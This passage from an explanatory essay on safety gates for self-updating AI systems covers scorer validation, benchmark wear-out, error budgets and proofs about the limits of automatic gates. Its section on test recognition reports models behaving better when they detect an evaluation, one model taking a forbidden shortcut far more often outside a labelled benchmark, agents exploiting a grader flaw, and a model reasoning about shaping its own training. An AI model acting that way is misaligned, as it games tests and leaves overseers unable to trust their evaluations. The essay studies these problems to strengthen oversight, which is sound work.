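Locking the scorer does not correct its mistakes. In the DeepMind experiment described earlier, the agents exploited a flaw in the grader without needing to edit it. A developer should therefore test the scorer before freezing it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did this with a scorer they had written for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. They gave it known correct solutions to 50 tasks, and it marked 23 of them wrong. The faults had five causes, all in the scorer, and each would have counted against the model. It is just as necessary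 to check that known bad answers fail, for the same reason that Soni's checker has to catch broken gates.

### How a frozen test wears out

A test can be secure and accurate and still stop working, because the developer keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose it has 400 questions and the current version answers half of them correctly. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

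√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the developer tests 100 updates that change which questions the system gets right but leave its true accuracy at 50 per cent. The highest of 100 such scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the best update will appear to be about 6 points better. On 400 new questions it would probably fall back to about 50 per cent.

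The example assumes that each update reshuffles all the answers. If an update changed only one answer in ten, the luckiest of the 100 would still appear nearly 4 points better.

Building each update on the last makes this worse. Suppose again that each update changes one answer in ten at random, and the developer keeps the update whenever the score on the same 400 questions goes up. After 100 updates the score would be about 62 per cent, while true accuracy would still be 50, because each accepted version keeps its lucky answers and the next adds a few more. At Composer's five-hour cycle, 100 updates take three weeks.

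This can happen without the system seeing the questions, because choosing which versions survive carries information about the test into the system. Wei and colleagues make the same point in statistical terms, arguing that neither keeping a test secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons makes the test's later results independent of its earlier ones.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why test size matters. It first tries each new agent on ten tasks to check that it can do basic editing, and generally gives stronger agents more tasks. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20 per cent, the luckiest would probably solve at least five of those ten tasks and appear to have a success rate of at least 50 per cent. On 200 tasks, the luckiest would score only about 7 points above its true rate. Zhang and colleagues also found that the new features helped with other models and other benchmarks,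 which is better evidence of real improvement than a high score on the benchmark used to select them.

Questions can also leak directly. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench is so widely used that models have probably seen it in training. A self-updating agent with persistent memory could learn a question just by taking the test, so the gate should delete the tested copy. Each parent in the Darwin Gödel Machine also reads the logs of its own results. This is a good way to find faults, but a benchmark used this way can no longer serve as an independent gate.

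### New questions under fixed rules

The most reliable remedy is to draw new, hidden questions for every decision. Wei and colleagues give a rule for how large a gain the developer should then demand. In a simplified form, the gate accepts an update only if its measured gain over the current version is greater than

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m)

where m is the number of new questions in each round, K is the number of candidates per round, T is the number of rounds, and δ is the risk the developer will tolerate of accepting even one false improvement in the whole series.

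Over 500 rounds with one candidate each and a 5 per cent risk, a candidate would need to gain 21 points with 400 questions a round. Reducing the required gain to 2 points would take about 46,000 new questions a round, or 23 million in total. The number of rounds matters much less than the number of questions, because even a single round with 400 questions would require a gain of 12 points.

The rule is so demanding because it assumes almost nothing about how scores vary. If each update changes only about one answer in ten, a standard approximation gives about 3,500 questions a round for the same 2-point margin. That is feasible for a program that can check its own tasks automatically, but it would be expensive for anything that needs human judgement, such as whether advice to a distressed user was sound.

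An inaccurate scorer raises the requirement further. If its score for each version may be wrong by up to 3 points, the measured gain has to exceed the margin by another 6 points, because the scorer may overrate the new version and underrate the old one. Adding more questions does not reduce this error. The developer has to check the scorer against independent human assessments or outcomes, and again whenever the scorer changes.

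When new questions are scarce, the developer can limit how much each test reveals. The update process doesn't need the exact score or a list of the questions it got wrong. Reporting only acceptance or rejection leaks less information, though still some. The developer can also screen candidates on a separate practice set and send only a few to the hidden test.

Wei and colleagues also point to two methods from 2015 that make it safer to reuse a hidden test. The reusable holdout, developed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, compares the score on the practice data with the score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it reports only the practice score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the hidden score with random noise added, and it limits the number of such reports. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, reveals a new score only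 when an entry beats the previous best by a set margin.

Both methods make a test last longer, but they miss small improvements. In the example with 400 questions, requiring a gain of more than 8 points would usually reject all 100 updates that changed nothing. It would also reject nearly nine in ten updates that truly added 5 points.

Replacing the questions seems to conflict with the idea of a frozen evaluation. If last month's version scored 75 per cent and this month's scores 78 per cent on new questions, the system may have improved or the questions may be easier. The reference version can settle this if it takes both tests:

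| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 70 | 74 |
| Version in service at the time | 75 | 78 |
| Lead over the reference | 5 | 4 |

When the test questions change, a system's score can rise by 3 points while its lead over the reference version shrinks by 1. The developer can therefore replace the questions but freeze their source, the method of drawing them, the scorer and the required lead over the reference version. This roughly doubles the amount of testing, and the developer must keep the reference version and its software environment working for as long as anyone compares against it.

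A small sealed set that never changes is still useful for detecting slow decline. The developer might open it four times a year and give the results only to the people who approve changes of reference version. At that rate, 100 comparisons would take 25 years.

The system can skew a test drawn from recent users' questions, because it affects who uses it and what they ask. If a version answers poorly in one language, speakers of that language may leave, and the next test would then contain fewer of their questions. The developer should keep each important group of questions, including those about rare emergencies, at a constant share of the test even when traffic changes.

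Sometimes the scorer has to change too, as KPI formulas do when new failure codes appear. The safe way to change it is to score both the reference version and the current version of the system under the old and new rules before switching, at a time when no update is waiting for a decision. Otherwise, higher scores from an easier scorer could be mistaken for an improvement in the system.

### Systems that recognise a test

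A handover function gives the same output for the same measurements whether or not anyone is evaluating it. A language model does not always do so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigations found Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to be more aware of their situation than its other recent models. Such a model may recognise when someone is testing it.

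Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. The post reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. It criticises the company for saying little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, which is what matters for a gate.

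A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 per cent to 53. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. Still, a gate that allowed cheating in at most 10 per cent of runs would have passed Fable 5.2 only when the prompt included that sentence.

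Without anyone intending it, a self-updating system could drift towards behaving better in tests than outside them. If one update reduces cheating everywhere and another reduces it only in recognisable tests, both get the same score from a gate made of recognisable tests. The second update could therefore pass as easily as the first, and after hundreds of updates the difference between tested and untested behaviour could be considerable.

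The developer may not be able to rely on the model's reasoning to identify and discard the tests it recognised as tests. OpenAI found that, by the end of one kind of training, the reasoning in some scenarios had become so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in a test or in training. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

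Models may also reason about the training itself. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions will shape future models (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In the report's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Højmark and Newman want developers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. A system that learns continuously never has a finished model, so its developer would need to search samples of the training records from every update cycle.

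Passing a recognisable test at the gate is therefore evidence of how the model behaves in tests. The developer can learn more by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and can reject an update if the results differ by more than a set amount. A gap as wide as 34 against 7 per cent would be clear in 50 runs of each version. A small gap is less informative, because a model that is quick to suspect a test may suspect one in both versions.

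Replaying conversations from real use helps, but the field trial gives the best comparison, at least for behaviour common enough to be counted. If the trial finds clearly more misbehaviour than the gate test did, the developer should roll back the update and stop relying on the gate test for later updates until someone has explained the difference.

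## What any gate can and cannot guarantee

Even a gate with fresh questions and a reliable scorer will sometimes let a harmful change through, and a system that updates itself gives it many chances to do so. Suppose that at each update there is a 1 per cent chance that the change is harmful and gets past the gate. Over 500 updates, or about fifteen weeks at Composer's pace, the chance that this never happens is

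0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 per cent. Two theoretical papers from 2026 prove that some stronger guarantees are out of reach. Their assumptions leave developers more room than their conclusions suggest, and mobile operators have managed without such guarantees all along.

### How errors add up

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they are not, the expected number of false acceptances is still five, but they cluster differently. If every update tested the same blind spot, the gate might have a 99 per cent chance of making no errors and a 1 per cent chance of failing all 500 times.

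Successive updates to a self-updating system are likely to be somewhat dependent, because each version learns from the one before. Harm can also come from a combination of updates, which an error rate measured on single updates would miss. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) argues that treating each update as an indivisible unit obscures which of its lasting changes matter for later safety.

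Medical statisticians call the gradual decline that results from repeated approvals "bio-creep". In the simulations of *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval policy did not control the overall error rate. Policies that controlled this rate limited bio-creep and still approved good updates nearly as well. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that this control works only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

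Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply the idea to AI systems that modify themselves. The developer chooses a total risk δ of ever accepting an update that is no improvement, and allots the kth test the share

α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1))

The shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests follow. If δ is 5 per cent, the first test may wrongly accept a worthless update 2.5 per cent of the time, and the 500th about once in five million. This limit holds even if the tests are not independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Each test must still be valid given everything that happened before it.

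Stricter tests need more evidence. If an update truly raises the score by μ, the developer can accept it with probability at least 1 − β by using more than

(2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

new questions. For a gain of 2 percentage points and an 80 per cent chance of accepting it, the first test needs about 51,000 questions and the 500th about 135,000. The permitted error has shrunk by a factor of 125,000, but the number of questions has not even tripled.

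Wu and colleagues tested the error budget in simulated runs of 40 rounds. In one set, a system that adopted any change that looked good on eight quick comparisons made at least one bad change in 76.5 per cent of runs. With the error budget, the system made no bad changes in 2,000 runs, but it needed about nine times as much evidence. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent risk at each update did just as well.

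In a second set of runs, the ordinary test made an error in just under 4 per cent, and the budget cut this to 0.2 per cent or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that made no difference. But when the available gains were small, the test accepted only about a quarter as many good updates with the budget as without it. A lifetime budget therefore makes most sense where a single false acceptance would do serious harm.

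Developers can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reuses scores from earlier rounds and stops each comparison once the result is clear. On six recorded runs in which a small Qwen model rewrote its own instructions, the method used 19 per cent of all possible scores and reached no wrong verdict. Its guarantee covers only the table of scores, so it cannot make up for badly chosen tasks.

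Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove that if the error risks of all updates total 5 per cent, the final system has at least a 95 per cent chance of beating the original by the sum of the gains guaranteed for each update. Their basic rule limits how much performance may change on tasks the system already handles, and it counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss. If that limit is 2 points and measurement errors total 1 point, the rule cannot approve any update once the system scores about 97 per cent. A finer rule that measures the actual losses can approve updates above that score, but smaller gains can take more and more testing to confirm.

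*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents an agent built around a fixed error budget of this kind. Sengupta acknowledges that such agents violate the assumption behind most theoretical guarantees, because the changing system also produces the data and the evaluator.

### When a classifier must stop accepting

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can limit its total risk for ever and still let improvements through. Let δ(n) be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposed update if that update is unsafe, and τ(n) the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. The March 2026 paper sets two conditions:

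- δ(1) + δ(2) + δ(3) + … stays finite
- τ(1) + τ(2) + τ(3) + … grows without bound

If the errors are independent, the first condition leaves some chance of never accepting an unsafe update. A constant error rate of 1 per cent fails this condition, while a rate of 0.01/n² at the nth update meets it, because the rates add up to about 0.016. The second condition rules out a gate that stays safe by rejecting everything. If its sum were finite, the system would accept only a finite number of safe updates and then stop improving.

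The theorem concerns classifiers, which judge an update by some of its measurable features. In the simplest case, the classifier gives each update a score and accepts it above a threshold. Suppose the scores of unsafe updates follow a bell curve, and those of safe updates follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation. Raising the threshold then shuts out both kinds:

| Unsafe updates accepted | Safe updates accepted |
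|---|---|
| 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.009% |

For these two curves, the inequality behind the theorem comes to

τ ≤ 2.72 × δ^(2/3)

If δ(n) is 0.01/n², the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/3), so its sum over all n is finite. Even if every proposal were safe, the gate would accept less than half an update on average over its lifetime. Scrivens also gives a ceiling for a finite number of updates. If the false-acceptance rates over a million updates are allowed to total 1, this classifier can accept at most 87 safe updates on average.

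The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe updates overlap, as these curves do, and that the error rates fall at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p greater than 1. Scrivens concedes that with a slower decline, such as 1/(n (ln n)²), the best classifier may meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the amount of overlap stays within bounds. This assumption is the easiest to challenge, because a developer can ask more questions.

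The separation between the curves grows with the square root of the number of questions. Sixteen times as many questions would increase it from one standard deviation to four, and a gate that accepts 1 per cent of unsafe updates would then accept 95 per cent of safe ones instead of 9 per cent. Adding questions helps only if the harm shows up in the answers, because an unsafe update that looks safe on every question will still pass.

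Wu and colleagues do not cite Scrivens, but their work is the closest to a reply. In their scheme, the error rates have a finite total, and the gate can keep accepting gains of a given size because it collects more evidence each time. They also prove a narrower version of the limit. Under certain conditions, if the error rates have a finite total and every test has the same cap on evidence, the gate eventually stops accepting updates. They decline to conclude that every safe system must stop improving.

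The second condition is also an odd goal, since it counts accepted updates rather than the amount of improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that gains on a bounded score must eventually shrink. A 100-point scale has room for only 50 gains of 2 points, and a developer might be satisfied with those.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters, and all failed the two conditions. One accepted 37 per cent of unsafe updates and only 42 per cent of safe ones. Another rejected everything after the 42nd step.

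These classifiers judged the controller mostly from its parameters or statistics about them, without running it in full. On three other simulated robots, the measured separation was below 0.1 standard deviations, which is hardly better than guessing. Two other kinds of gate accepted no unsafe controllers once they could run the controller through the full safety test. Evaluations of AI models also run the model, so the classifiers' failures are weak evidence about how well those evaluations work.

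### What a proof can cover

A verifier accepts an update only if it can prove that the update is safe, so it makes no false acceptances as long as the proof is sound. The one Scrivens proposes works by distance. Start with a controller that keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle, and suppose that moving its weights by a distance d shifts the robot's path by at most L × d. Every controller within

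r = m / L

of the original is then safe on the same routes. In one experiment m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so r was 0.0073. The verifier accepted 500 small updates out of 500, and none was unsafe.

This is an adjustment range around a reference version, except that someone has worked out what a change of a given size can do. To go beyond the range, the developer has to run the full safety test on a newer version and set a new range around that version.

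Scrivens compares the classifier's 87 accepted updates per million with about 500,000 for the verifier, but the comparison is unfair because the verifier's updates were about thirty times smaller in this experiment. The verifier accepts half the proposals only if they are very small, and it accepted none when tested on updates of the classifiers' size. Also, if every update within the range is safe, a gate that accepted all of them would make no mistakes either.

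The proof also depends on an accurate value of L. A researcher who estimates L by sampling may miss a direction in which the system is more sensitive. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, where the software re-estimated L as it went, one of five runs produced false acceptances, letting through 6 unsafe updates in 400 checks (1.5 per cent).

Deciding what to prove is much harder for a large model. In the GPT-2 experiment, "safe" meant that a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text stayed below twice its starting value. A model could meet that condition and still help someone commit fraud.

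For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, "safe" meant passing ten adversarial prompts. Even if those ten were a random sample, a model that passed them all could still fail on a quarter of such prompts. In a second run with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined, and the final model failed it. Both runs relied on estimates of L. The bound that Scrivens derives mathematically allows only about two training steps in a model of this size.

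Developers can prove more about the software around a model than about the model's behaviour. They can show that an agent cannot write to a protected folder or exceed a spending limit. They can also show, as Soni did, that a model of the gate's logic follows its rules. But they cannot prove that an AI model will never give harmful advice, because harmful advice has no formal definition. Proof is therefore best kept for permissions and limits on actions, while behaviour still needs statistical tests.

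### Why no automatic gate is perfect

Even a precise definition of improvement would not make a perfect gate possible. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) treats agents as computer programs and proves that, for programs in general, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent outputs 0. Someone then proposes a replacement that contains a copy of the gate and works as follows:

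1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The gate either accepts this candidate, which is then no better than the current agent, or rejects it and misses an improvement. A standard theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Giving the gate an easier task doesn't help. Moser and colleagues show that no procedure can always find even one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one, because the list can include the same trick. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help either, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate. Hiding the gate's code makes the awkward candidate harder to write, but that candidate still exists.

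A gate can easily guarantee that it never accepts a bad update, by rejecting everything, or that it never misses a good one, by accepting everything. Requiring a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, is more useful. Such a gate makes no false acceptances but misses infinitely many real improvements. Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, was not worried by the limits of proof, arguing that humans cannot do much either if nobody can prove a change useful. This seems to overlook that people often adopt a change on good evidence and undo it if they turn out to be wrong.

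The theorem does not establish how common such candidates are, and an ordinary update does not contain a copy of its gate. The closest practical case is a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Moser and colleagues note that useful gates remain possible in restricted settings, and that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human.

An earlier paper used similar mathematics to argue that nobody could guarantee that a superintelligence would stay contained. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objected to popular summaries that took the paper to rule out designing complex AI systems without unintended consequences. If those summaries were right, formal verification would be a waste of effort. The same caution applies here, since a proof that no method works for every program does not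 stop engineers from verifying a particular one.

If each candidate's running time and the number of proposals are limited, a gate can again guarantee that it will find an improvement, measured by the timed score, whenever the proposals include one. It runs each candidate for a fixed time, compares the scores and picks one that beats the current agent. A candidate can no longer defeat the gate by running the whole gate inside itself, because that would take longer than the candidate's time limit.

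### Better scores, worse system

A time limit creates a different problem, for which Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates. Suppose a gate gives an agent ten tasks and stops each one after ten minutes. At first the agent solves all ten correctly, but always takes longer than that. Each update makes it quick on one more task and wrong on another:

| Update | Right within ten minutes (the gate's score) | Right, but too slow | Wrong | True score |
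|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, correctly by its own measure, while the number of tasks the agent can solve falls by half. The starting point is artificial, since few developers would deploy an agent that scores zero. But with 90 more tasks that every version solves quickly, the gate's score would rise from 90 to 95 out of 100, which would look like ordinary progress, while the true score would fall from 100 to 95.

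Comparing each version with the reference version catches many slow declines, but it would not catch this one, because under the same time limit the reference version scores 0 and the latest version scores 5. To see the decline, the developer has to give both versions more time. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a short limit for routine decisions and an occasional test with a longer one. It is still unknown how fast quality can fall if the system adapts to the schedule of the longer tests.

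The chain needs only a loss that the gate cannot observe, and it can happen without cheating or chance errors. The same could happen with an assistant whose A/B tests last three days if users take months to become dependent on it.

### What a false acceptance costs

Mobile operators don't meet Scrivens's first condition and don't try to. Their loops make so many changes that some errors are certain, but most errors affect one area, show up in the counters and disappear when someone restores the old value. For this kind of error, the cost matters more than the chance of a clean record. Roughly,

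expected loss = number of updates × false-acceptance rate × harm per hour × hours until undone

where the false-acceptance rate is the share of all updates that are harmful and get through.

A hypothetical network has 100,000 cells like the motorway cell, each with 60 failed handovers a day, and its software makes a million changes in a month. A bad change adds 30 failures a day, or 1.25 an hour. A hypothetical AI model serves 400 million requests a day and goes through 500 updates, and a bad update makes one response in 10,000 harmful. In both cases, 1 per cent of changes or updates are bad and get through, and the operator or developer undoes each one after a day.

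| | Handover settings | Model serving every user |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| False-acceptance rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per hour | 1.25 failed handovers | About 1,670 harmful responses |
| Hours until undone | 24 | 24 |
| Expected loss | 300,000 failed handovers | 200,000 harmful responses |
| Loss per false acceptance | 30 | 40,000 |

The 10,000 bad changes the network accepts raise its failed handovers by about a sixth of 1 per cent, from a normal monthly total of 180 million. The model accepts only five bad updates, but each does harm on a far larger scale, and a harmful response can be much worse than a failed handover. Releasing each version to 1 per cent of users first would cut the hourly harm by a factor of 100 during the trial.

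In February 2024, one change to AT&T's network caused an outage that blocked over 92 million calls, about 300 times the expected loss from the million handover changes. The change affected equipment that the whole network depended on. In this respect, a model that serves every user is more like that equipment than like a cell. A note in a single user's memory is more like a handover setting, provided other agents don't read it.

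The last term doesn't apply to irreversible harm, because the formula assumes that the loss grows steadily and stops when someone undoes the change. A leaked password, for example, does its damage at once. For such harm, a fixed loss for each false acceptance has to replace the last two terms, and the developer has to reduce either the number of false acceptances or the damage each can do.

Harm that is hard to notice increases the last term instead, the time to detection. If the developer notices four of the model's five bad updates within a day but misses the fifth until a quarterly test 90 days later, the four cause 160,000 harmful responses and the fifth causes 3.6 million, or 96 per cent of the total. The changes that are hardest to detect are also the most likely to pass the gate, so multiplying the average values of the terms would understate the loss. A harm that nobody ever detects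 would not appear in the measured false-acceptance rate.

For irreversible harm, the developer would need a very low false-acceptance rate and good evidence of it. Suppose the aim is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster over 500 updates. Each update can then carry a risk of at most 2 in a million. If one proposed update in 1,000 would be disastrous, the gate can miss at most 1 in 500 of those. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would require the gate to reject every one of about 1,500 varied disastrous updates. A developer is unlikely to have that many examples, or to know whether one in 1,000 is the right figure. A spending limit that the agent cannot change caps the financial damage even if the developer doesn't know how often disastrous updates are proposed or how often the gate misses them.
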